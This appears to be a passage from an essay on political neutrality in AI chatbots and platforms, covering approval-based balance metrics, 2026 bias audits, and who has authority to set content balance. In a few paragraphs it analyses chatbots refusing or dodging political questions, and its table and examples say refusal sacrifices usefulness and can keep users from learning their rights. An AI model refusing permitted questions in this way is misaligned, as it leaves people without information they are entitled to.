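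Another standard is how many views an answer covers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for a model that gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the set of ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score:

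Overton score = accepted views that the answer represents / all accepted views

If there are five accepted views on the death penalty, an answer that represents two of them scores 0.4. In a study with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models, the models' average scores were close to that, between 0.35 and 0.41.

Adding a view to an answer can only raise its score, even if the addition makes the answer tedious or puts off people who object to that view. The score also depends on the list of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the result reflects who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and what researchers did when the judges disagreed.

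Coverage and lack of slant can conflict. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between Overton scores and political neutrality. This may be because readers see answers that include radical views as slanted and cautious answers that omit them as neutral.

### Maximum equal approval

In 2025 Stray proposed maximum equal approval, a standard that picks the answer approved as highly as possible, and equally, by opposing sides. Stray and colleagues have since given it a precise form. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer wins from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The balanced answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

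y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose a chatbot could respond to a question about the death penalty in three ways.

| Response | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap in points | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for the death penalty only | 85% | 30% | 55 | Yes |
| The case for each side | 60% | 58% | 2 | Yes |
| A refusal to discuss it | 20% | 20% | 0 | No |

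Both sides prefer the two-sided answer to the refusal, so the refusal isn't on the frontier and the rule excludes it. Of the two remaining answers, the rule chooses the two-sided one because it has the smaller gap. A rule that only minimised the gap would choose the refusal, because both sides dislike it equally.

Low approval doesn't rule out an answer if no better one exists. Stray thinks that even the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20 per cent approval from each side.

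Researchers could also measure imbalance by the ratio between the two scores or by the approval of the less satisfied side. In theory, all these measures lead to the same answer, because a writer could keep adjusting the text until the two sides were equally satisfied. But researchers test only a few answers, so the choice of measure can matter. Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 55 per cent of the other approve of one answer, while 54 and 56 per cent approve of a second. Both answers are on the frontier. The second has the smaller gap, but choosing it would lower the first side's approval by 26 points to raise the other's by one. It seems more sensible to compare approval on the less satisfied side, which favours the first answer by 55 per cent to 54. Stray and colleagues tried all three measures on their own data and found little difference.

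Stray and colleagues defend the standard by comparing neutral AI models to mediators, who need both parties to trust them. They think a society similarly needs some AI models that opponents can all trust, alongside others that argue for a cause. Without models trusted by all sides, hostile groups would each rely on a separate source of information.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 American issues that depend largely on values, including abortion, gun control and student debt. For each issue, they adapted ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. One was, "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

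Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of up to about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph of the same length and ended with the trade-offs.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each person stated a position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer by how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval, where 0 means strong disapproval, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong approval. The last column gives the share of issues on which each type of answer came closest to maximum equal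 approval.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best by this standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

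The two sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally. Paragraphs of equal length didn't guarantee this, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought GPT had chosen poor arguments for its view. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Each side gave the balanced answers approval ratings 0.06 lower than answers that argued only its own case, a drop of about 8 per cent. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Some people objected to hearing from the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

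On average, people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that argued their own side, partly because they were fairly tolerant. Even answers that argued only against their position scored just below neutral. Balanced answers scored 0.21 higher than those, and answers that argued a person's own side scored 0.27 higher. This suggests a company could offer balanced answers without driving partisans away. But people in the study read only one answer on each issue, and someone who uses a chatbot every day might gradually come to prefer one that agrees with her.

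The default answers of four of the five models did better with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap, at 0.12. Grok's default answers had almost no gap, but they reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's gap was also small partly because leanings in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. On school vouchers and hate speech, most models' default answers did better with conservatives. Answers to partisan questions won less approval than answers to neutral ones, so tests with neutral wording probably overstate how well the models do.

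The study is better evidence about types of answer than about individual answers. Each answer had only about 19 raters, so the researchers averaged over the ten questions on an issue to find the best type. But their definition applies to each question separately, and a different answer might have been best on a given question.

It is also unclear what approval measures. Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, and warned against asking whether it is the text they want. The larger study's main results come from responses to the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the question he warned against. Stray and colleagues reply that the wording makes little difference, because people's responses to the various statements correlated strongly. But on average, people rated answers that argued only their own case at least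 as fair as the balanced ones, so they seem to have judged fairness partly by whether they agreed with the answer. The standard can still work because it gives the other side an equal say, but it relies on the two sides' biases cancelling out.

### Strategic ratings, unjust demands and settled facts

Suppose a company trains its chatbot on people's ratings, and supporters of the death penalty find out. If everyone rates honestly, a two-sided answer wins 60 per cent approval from supporters and 58 from opponents, while an answer tilted towards supporters wins 75 and 45. The gaps are 2 points and 30 points, so the rule picks the two-sided answer. But if many supporters pretend to dislike both answers, their approval might fall to 30 per cent for the two-sided answer and 47 for the tilted one. The gaps are then 28 points and 2 points, and the rule picks the tilted answer. A determined camp can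 keep a correction from appearing in Community Notes, but under this rule it can pull the answer in its own direction.

Even if everyone rates honestly, the rule will favour one side if that side is more suspicious than the other, and strong partisans often see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A company could check for this by comparing how each side rates the best case for its own view. In PARETO those ratings were 0.74 and 0.75, so neither side seems to have been much harder to please. Participants also had little reason to exaggerate, but activists rating a popular chatbot might have plenty of reason to.

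Stray and colleagues discuss another kind of manipulation, the use of misleading arguments in the answer itself. They expect people to reject weak arguments for their own side and deceptive ones for the other, which should leave the best fair case for each. This is plausible for familiar arguments that opponents know how to rebut, but people would not reject an invented statistic if nobody recognised it as false.

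The standard gives some protection against unjust majorities. If 90 per cent of a country wants to take the vote away from a minority and 10 per cent objects, the objectors' approval counts as much as everyone else's. But the majority's approval counts too, so the chatbot would probably have to present the proposal as one of two respectable options.

Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the injustice between them. Stray and colleagues take this seriously but give three replies:

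- Powerless groups are often minorities, which equal weighting favours.
- Openly favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information.
- People often dispute which side has more power.

The reply about minorities fails when the minority holds the power, as American slaveholders did. Worry about driving people away is a practical reason for restraint, but it doesn't make the resulting answer just. Stray and colleagues accept that a chatbot should not represent some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, so the standard needs a separate rule for deciding which sides are significant.

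The rule works less well on settled facts. If someone asks whether the 2020 US election was stolen, an accurate answer might get 90 per cent approval from one party and 35 from the other, while an evasive answer gets 55 from each. The rule would select the evasive answer and create false balance. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, but they suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust, and they hope that people's objections to misleading claims will push answers towards accuracy. In the election example, many people would object to the accurate answer. As with Community Notes, a company could first use evidence to exclude inaccurate answers and then choose among the rest by approval.

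### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no definition can make an answer completely neutral. A moderate position is still a political position, and saying nothing favours the stronger side, as in Raz's example of the quarrelling children. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and other people can't observe the intentions behind it. AI models also pick up bias from their training text and raters. Because their answers vary at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer.

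These are good reasons to doubt that an answer could be neutral in every sense at once, but they don't rule out meeting a particular standard of neutrality. For example, GPT's balanced answers came within 0.01 of equal approval on average, and an answer can set out two opposing cases without recommending a compromise.

Fisher and colleagues think approximate neutrality is worth pursuing, and compare eight techniques for achieving it on five qualities: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over the information they get. They judge that every technique falls short on at least one.

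| Technique | What happens | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels the bias | Safety, fairness |
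| Uniform neutrality | The model answers similarly whatever it knows about the user | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares her leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The company discloses the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different systems give different answers | Safety, clarity |

Some ways of trying to stay neutral can backfire. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model avoids the question by stating the current share, she may think it endorses that share. Refusing to answer could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A model that refused only one side's requests would also be biased, even if each refusal looked neutral.

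The right technique therefore depends on the question, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers could use a fixed decision tree to choose one. The public could inspect such a tree, but it would handle unusual questions badly and reflect the biases of whoever designed it.

Uniform neutrality means giving every user the same answer, and reflective neutrality means matching each user's politics, so a company that meets one standard fails the other. Anyone who audits a chatbot has to decide which standard, if either, counts as success.

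### Why the 2026 audits disagreed

Three audits in 2026 came to different conclusions about chatbots' politics. A Washington Post test found clear political leanings (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). Bruinsma and colleagues found that none of the six models they tested clearly preferred any Swedish party, a result Chalmers University of Technology presented as reassuring in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found that the slant depended on the user (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

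| | Washington Post | Chalmers | Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | US policy questions, with answers of at most 30 words | 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish proposals | Questions about the US midterms |
| Access | Directly to the models, without a user's history | Directly to the models, without a user's history | Through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts |
| Measure | Whether an answer included left-leaning positions, right-leaning ones or both | Support for each proposal, and distance from each party | Change in slant when ChatGPT used its memory of the user |
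| Judge | A reporter | One AI model | Two AI models |

The Post and the Swedish researchers ranked GPT and Gemini in opposite orders. In the Post's test, GPT was the most one-sided model and gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 per cent. In the Swedish test, GPT was the most neutral model. Most of its texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini. The two audits may have used different versions of the models, and they also asked the models for very different things.

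The thirty-word limit leaves little room for balance. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space to add context, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic's point is fair as a comment on ordinary use, but Gemini included both sides within the same limit, so the limit didn't force the other models to choose one. Answers also score better on the Post's measure for including a second side, whatever that side is. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory to take its resources. Someone who thinks that view is unacceptable would count this against Gemini.

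The Swedish measure has a different problem, which is that its supposedly neutral requests used wording that invites support, such as "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". On 50 of the proposals, most of Grok's texts argued only in favour, and no model mostly opposed any proposal. Since the proposals came from both left and right, a model that supported all of them could appear politically centrist.

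The comparison with parties is also hard to interpret. The researchers placed each model on a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), but each party could score only −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that scored zero on everything would be one point from a party with a mild position and two points from a party with a strong one, so it would appear closest to whichever party had the mildest positions. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, by margins that were not statistically significant. For GPT, which was usually neutral, this result may reflect the scale more than its politics. The researchers also had not finished checking the AI model's classifications against human judgements.

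Grok 4.3 took part in both audits. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but that even more of its answers were exclusively left-leaning. In the Swedish test, it stood out as more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether staff in health care and schools should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. These findings are compatible because the Post compared Grok's left-leaning answers with its right-leaning ones, while the Swedish researchers compared Grok with other models. If most models lean left, Grok could be more conservative than the others and still lean left itself.

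Audits that combine several standards in one figure are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which 90 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers contained a factual error, but the combined figure doesn't show how many were biased.

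The Post and the Swedish researchers tested models that had no information about the user, so they could not detect whether a chatbot answers some users differently from others. In the last days before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states send the same questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Repeating each question let them separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated each answer from −3, favouring Democrats, to +3, favouring Republicans.

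With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a little under a tenth of a point on that scale. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the shift seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) similarly found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief.

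An audit that averaged slant over all users could miss this effect, because shifts towards Democrats and Republicans would cancel out. The effect could even improve scores on a test of maximum equal approval if people on each side rated only the personalised answers they had received, because approval might rise on both sides while the gap stayed small. To prevent this, both sides have to rate the same answer, as they did in PARETO.

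## Who has the authority to set the balance

Someone has to choose and apply any standard of balance. Suppose a country is holding a referendum on assisted dying, and everyone agrees that a platform should give the two campaigns equal exposure. People could still object if the platform's owner imposed that rule on his own, or if the government imposed it while campaigning for one side. They would accept the rule but deny that the owner or the government had the right to make it.

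Lazar judges anyone who governs public communication by three standards. Substantive justification concerns what their power is for, such as giving both campaigns a fair hearing. Procedural legitimacy concerns how they use it: whether they publish the rules in advance, apply them consistently and let people contest the results. Authority is the right to exercise the power at all. Lazar imagines an AI system that runs all public communication, distributes attention fairly and protects everybody's rights, but whose right to rule we could still question.

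In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar argues that authority has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. If one person decides how everyone else communicates and they can't influence him, they are not his equals, however wisely he decides. They also lose the chance to shape the terms on which they live together.

Raz had a different account of authority, on which people have reason to obey an authority if they will do better that way than by relying on their own judgement. That gives experts a claim to authority on matters of fact. A statistician, for example, can give a more reliable figure for how many Dutch patients choose assisted dying than a show of hands would. But how much exposure each campaign deserves depends partly on values that may have no correct ranking, and few people can claim to be reliably better than others at weighing them. The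 decision also differs from picking which side of the road people drive on, where any choice will do as long as somebody makes it, because the balance of exposure in a referendum campaign could affect who wins.

### Companies and the right to edit

Companies know their own systems best, and they can sometimes protect users from governments that want to silence them. Companies also claim the same freedom as a newspaper editor to choose what to publish. The U.S. Supreme Court largely accepted this claim in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted content moderation.

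The Court asked whether a company was expressing something of its own, and whether making it carry other people's messages would alter that expression. In earlier cases, the Court had ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticised, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a gay and lesbian group. But it had allowed California to make a shopping mall let people hand out leaflets, since the owner did not claim to be expressing anything by running a mall. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, said the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube were like the newspaper and the parade. Both companies have long lists of speech they disfavour and use them to decide what to remove, label or push down.

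On this reasoning, a platform is protected because it makes judgements about speech. The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and shows them whatever they seem to want. A company that made no judgements about content might therefore have a weaker legal defence against regulation than one with firm opinions about it.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about AI. She asked whether any human has made a choice that the Constitution protects if a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines what that means. The question is now practical because language models do much of this work and differ widely in what they treat as hateful. In the Florida case, which went back to a lower court, state officials argued that algorithms make the decisions without human involvement. Mike Masnick,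 who writes for the website Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that Judge Robert Hinkle had rejected this argument and held that the First Amendment applies to feeds that mix human and automated judgement, because people still write the standards.

In *Moody*, the Court did not strike down either law but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the services the laws might cover. Justice Samuel Alito called most of Kagan's opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that later courts need not follow, as Hudson (2024) notes in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)*.

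A legal right to edit is also different from authority in Lazar's sense. A newspaper's owner may fill it with one side of the referendum, and readers can buy another paper. Lazar thinks a platform does more than a newspaper because it sets the terms on which its users deal with one another. He denies that a company in this position can treat its rules as mere self-expression.

Companies can point out that users agreed to the rules when they signed up, which Lazar thinks counts for something but is not enough. Someone who leaves a dominant network loses her audience and doesn't get another public forum in exchange. Platforms also affect people who never joined, such as a patient whose right to an assisted death depends on how other people vote. And a group has to decide together on a common system of communication, which users don't do by each clicking "I agree".

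#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has tried to answer some of these objections by giving up part of its power. In 2020 its Oversight Board, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and former politicians, began hearing appeals against Meta's decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company unless carrying them out would break the law, but its policy recommendations are not binding.

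The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. Facebook then set a term of two years. This improved the procedure, because a user could now find out what the penalty was and when it would end.

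The same case showed the Board's limits. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven, including some about how its ranking had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The Board could rule on whether Trump was allowed to post, but it could not find out how much the company had amplified him. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board complained that the company had announced the changes hastily, but it could not restore the old rules.

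Lazar thinks that the Board's decisions are often reasonable and its procedures good, but that it has no authority to govern because Meta created it, decides what it may consider, and controls how its decisions take effect. A board of excellent judges would lack this authority for the same reasons.

Lazar allows companies some authority for now. He thinks competence is enough to justify it where institutions have failed and nothing better exists, provided that the company aims at just communication and works towards proper regulation. This is sensible as a stopgap, since someone has to run Facebook during a referendum even if better institutions do not exist yet. But a company that benefits from the lack of alternatives has a reason to prevent them, and Lazar's condition that it should help create them is hard to enforce.

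### Texas and the duty to carry every viewpoint

An elected legislature has a claim to set the balance that Mark Zuckerberg lacks, because voters chose it and can remove it. In 2021 the Texas legislature barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from "censoring" people for their viewpoints, which included removing a post, making it less visible or denying it an equal chance to be seen. Supporters compared platforms to telephone companies, which may not cut off a caller because they dislike her opinions. A federal appeals court agreed that platforms were more like conduits for information than newspapers.

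The Texas law requires platforms to treat viewpoints neutrally, and its consequences show why few people want neutrality without exceptions. The state's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove posts in favour of al-Qaeda only if it also removed posts against it. Kagan listed other views that platforms could no longer disfavour, including Nazi ideology and encouragement of teenage suicide. A platform might respond by banning whole subjects, so that it treated all views on them equally. In the referendum, it could ban all discussion of assisted dying to avoid hosting posts that urge sick people to kill themselves.

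The law's purpose was also less neutral than its wording. Its main sponsor said that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, and the governor made a similar complaint when he signed it. The Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". It thought that a government with the power to decide when speech is unbalanced, and to make speakers correct it, would be a worse problem than unequal access to an audience.

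Governments can still use other means, such as competition law, which the Court pointed to. The Court had also once upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, because the purpose was to keep those stations in business and not to change the mix of opinions. A state could similarly make it easier for users to move their followers from one platform to another. But Lazar wants democratic governments to oblige platforms to distribute attention more justly, and under the ruling some ways of doing that would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

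Florida's law banned "post-prioritization" for material by or about political candidates, which it defined as placing such material ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than other material. Every item in a feed is above or below some other item, so Judge Hinkle found that following the law as written was "literally impossible" unless the platform shut down. State officials replied that the legislature meant chronological order. The legislators had apparently assumed that posts have a natural order that platforms then change.

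Neither case is over. Hinkle refused to decide the Florida case without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* explains that an appeals court sent the Texas case back to a trial judge in November 2024 to gather more facts, and lists the case as ongoing a year later. According to NetChoice, one of the trade associations that sued, the Supreme Court left in place an injunction that stops Texas from enforcing its law.

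### The US government as a customer

A government that may not dictate what platforms publish can still choose what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies purchase. That December the director of the White House budget office told agencies how to apply them. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also known as memorandum M-26-04, states the principles as follows:

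- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

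The government has a good claim to set some standard here. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions speaks for the whole public, and taxpayers who disagree about politics all pay for it. Patten's objection to taxing everyone for a lacrosse stadium would apply to a chatbot that argued for one party. The order also cites a real failure, in which a model violated both principles by changing the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders.

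The two principles can conflict, however. Suppose a user asks whether large American employers discriminate against Black applicants. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a 2022 paper by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, describes an experiment in which about 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Employers responded to applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than to those with distinctively white names. A truth-seeking model should report this. But the order criticises models for incorporating concepts such as systemic racism, so an official could decide that a model has adopted a dogma if it calls the discrimination systemic, as the paper does. If the developer then trains the model to give equal space to the claim that these employers don't discriminate, the answer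 will look more neutral but describe the evidence less accurately.

The order's neutrality principle is better read as prohibiting only judgements that developers build in on purpose. On that reading, a model that reports the experiment satisfies both principles. But an official still has to decide whether "systemic" describes a pattern or expresses a political judgement, and that official can threaten to end the contract. Vought's memorandum directs agencies to write contracts that they can end if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

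The order names "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of a dogma, but the memorandum omits the example when it restates the principle. The memorandum also requires less than its title suggests. Vendors must supply documents such as a summary of how the model was trained and tested, along with a way for users to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies may ask for more, including the results of tests with pairs of politically opposed requests, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic already run. The memorandum sets no minimum score for models. This keeps the budget office from writing an official list of balanced answers, but vendors have to guess what will displease an agency.

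The rules have been moving into contracts during 2026. Agencies had until March to update their purchasing policies. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that included "unbiased AI principles". In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft, including those principles. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the agency made some of the changes industry groups wanted and that its contract language would take effect on 19 October. The terms could still change because the agency issued them before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The memorandum encourages national security systems to comply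 but doesn't bind them. In October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance in support of both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Legally, none of this affects what a chatbot tells the public, but in practice it might if a company finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for the government. The public would then get a balance that federal officials had specified for their own offices.

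### European duties and Chinese instructions

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a less direct approach than Texas did. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services create "systemic risks", and take reasonable steps to reduce any they find. These risks include harm to elections, civic discourse, and media freedom and pluralism. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A separate law, the European Media Freedom Act, generally requires the largest platforms to give a recognised news outlet 24 hours to respond before they restrict its content for breaking their rules.

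In the assisted dying referendum, EU law would require a platform to consider whether its ranking could distort the vote and to be ready to justify its answer, but it would not require equal exposure for the campaigns. Lazar favours roughly this arrangement, in which elected governments set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions. But he worries about its reach, because companies often change their services worldwide to comply with European rules, and people in Kenya or Peru have no vote in European elections.

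A broad mandate also leaves a lot of room for pressure. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the European commissioner then in charge of the Act, wrote to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. He warned Musk about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not agreed to the timing or wording of the letter. Whatever Breton intended, even a candidate's opponents should not want a regulator to write to a broadcaster hours before the candidate appears.

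However, outside scrutiny can be necessary. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid suspicions that a coordinated campaign had promoted one candidate on TikTok. The European Commission then investigated whether TikTok had managed the risks of its recommender system, a question TikTok could hardly be left to judge alone.

China's government openly tells platforms which values to promote. Under rules that took effect in 2022, recommendation services must uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". They must prominently display content that fits those values in places such as home pages, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows. The Communist Party decides which values count as mainstream, whether or not most Chinese users hold them.

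These rules also contain protections that many Western users would like. Platforms must let people turn off personalised recommendations, and may not use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. On Lazar's account, however, the Chinese government lacks the authority to set the balance, because citizens cannot vote it out or freely argue for different values. Clear rules and consistent enforcement would improve the procedure but would not give the government that authority. A defender could reply that every ranking promotes some values and that a government's are better than an advertiser's. That is a fair criticism of companies that pretend to have no values, but it doesn't show that the government has authority.

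Regulators were putting pressure on platforms before the rules existed. In 2018 they ordered ByteDance, which later became famous for TikTok, to close a joke-sharing app, without anyone asking its millions of users whether they wanted a different balance. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised for content that did not fit socialist core values and promised to increase his staff of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

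### Users who choose their own feeds

If neither companies nor governments have a good claim to set one balance for everyone, each person could set their own. One person could see both sides of the referendum equally, another could follow one campaign, and a third could avoid the subject. This respects individual liberty better than any common rule. It also suits value pluralism, because people don't have to agree on how to weigh their values.

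Bluesky, a social network similar to early Twitter, is the largest test of letting users choose their own ranking and moderation. Anyone can build a feed with its own ranking and share it with other users. Since 2024, outside groups have also been able to run moderation services, which label posts and accounts. Users subscribe to the services they trust and decide whether each label should hide a post, put a warning on it or do nothing. The company still sets a minimum by removing some content itself.

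Few people seem to choose their own feeds when they can. Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet studied about five million Bluesky users from the network's launch until May 2024 and found that people had created many feeds but relatively few users had adopted them. These early users were probably keener to experiment than most people. Defaults matter on X too, where most of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the default feed. The company still sets the balance for voters who never change their settings.

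Even a few active choosers can be useful, because the possibility that they will leave puts some pressure on the company. And people may use feeds more if choosing one is as easy as picking a radio station. But a simple menu has to be short, and whoever writes it decides which feeds people can choose from.

The larger worry is that people who each choose their own feed will end up in separate publics. Voters need to know what the other side is saying, if only to answer it. Lazar argues that the public can hold the powerful to account only if many people pay attention to the same thing and know that others are doing so too. No individual can create that shared attention by adjusting her own feed.

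Quelle and Bovet found that Bluesky's users mostly shared news from centre-left sources and showed little division on that measure. When they discussed Israel and the Palestinians, however, they split into two clear camps whose members mainly interacted with their own side. Custom feeds can't explain much of this if few people used them. The centre-left leaning in shared news suggests that people had already sorted themselves when they picked a network, before choosing any feed.

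User choice can also put the work of moderation on the wrong people. If a disabled man receives a stream of messages during the campaign telling him that his life isn't worth living, he can subscribe to a service that hides them. Lazar objects that this makes the targets of abuse responsible for policing it. The service also doesn't stop other people from seeing the messages and drawing conclusions about him.

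### Panels that stand in for the public

Most people don't want to spend time on content policy, but a few hundred might do so on behalf of the rest. Meta has held several "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The organisers recruit a broad sample of people and survey their opinions before and after they receive briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. In the first full forum, in 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In another, in 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave.

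This method improves on an ordinary poll because participants give their opinions after hearing arguments and information they might not have come across. It also has an advantage over a legislature, since participants don't need to win elections or please donors. But their authority is doubtful. The other users did not choose them and can't remove them. More importantly, Meta picked the topics and was free to ignore the results. Lazar warns of "participation theatre", in which a company advertises its democratic intentions while keeping control of the agenda and what happens afterwards.

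Controlling the agenda can be enough to control the result. Suppose a panel has to choose how a platform should divide attention between the two campaigns in the referendum. It could give them equal exposure, exposure in proportion to their support in the polls, or exposure in proportion to how highly independent reviewers rate the quality of their arguments. The panel contains three groups of equal size.

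| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Equal | Support | Quality |
| Group 2 | Support | Quality | Equal |
| Group 3 | Quality | Equal | Support |

Two thirds of the panel prefer equal exposure to support, two thirds prefer support to quality, and two thirds prefer quality to equal exposure. If the organiser starts with equal exposure against support, equal exposure wins but then loses to quality. If she starts with support against quality, support wins but then loses to equal exposure. If she starts with quality against equal exposure, quality wins but then loses to support. She can make any of the three win by choosing the order of the votes, even though everyone votes honestly.

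Real panels seldom face such a clear-cut case. They usually rate proposals one at a time, and a 2013 study of deliberative polls, co-written by the Stanford lab's director, James Fishkin, found that discussion tends to arrange people's preferences in a way that makes these cycles less likely. An organiser can more easily influence the result by leaving out an option. If a panel is allowed to discuss how Meta should label posts about the referendum, but not whether Meta should rank them by predicted engagement, it can't recommend a change to the ranking.

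#### Public input to chatbots

AI companies have used smaller exercises to help decide how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Pol.is, software that groups people who vote alike, and it identified two groups. The organisers supplied some opening statements, removed unsuitable proposals, and kept the statements that had support in both groups. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting list.

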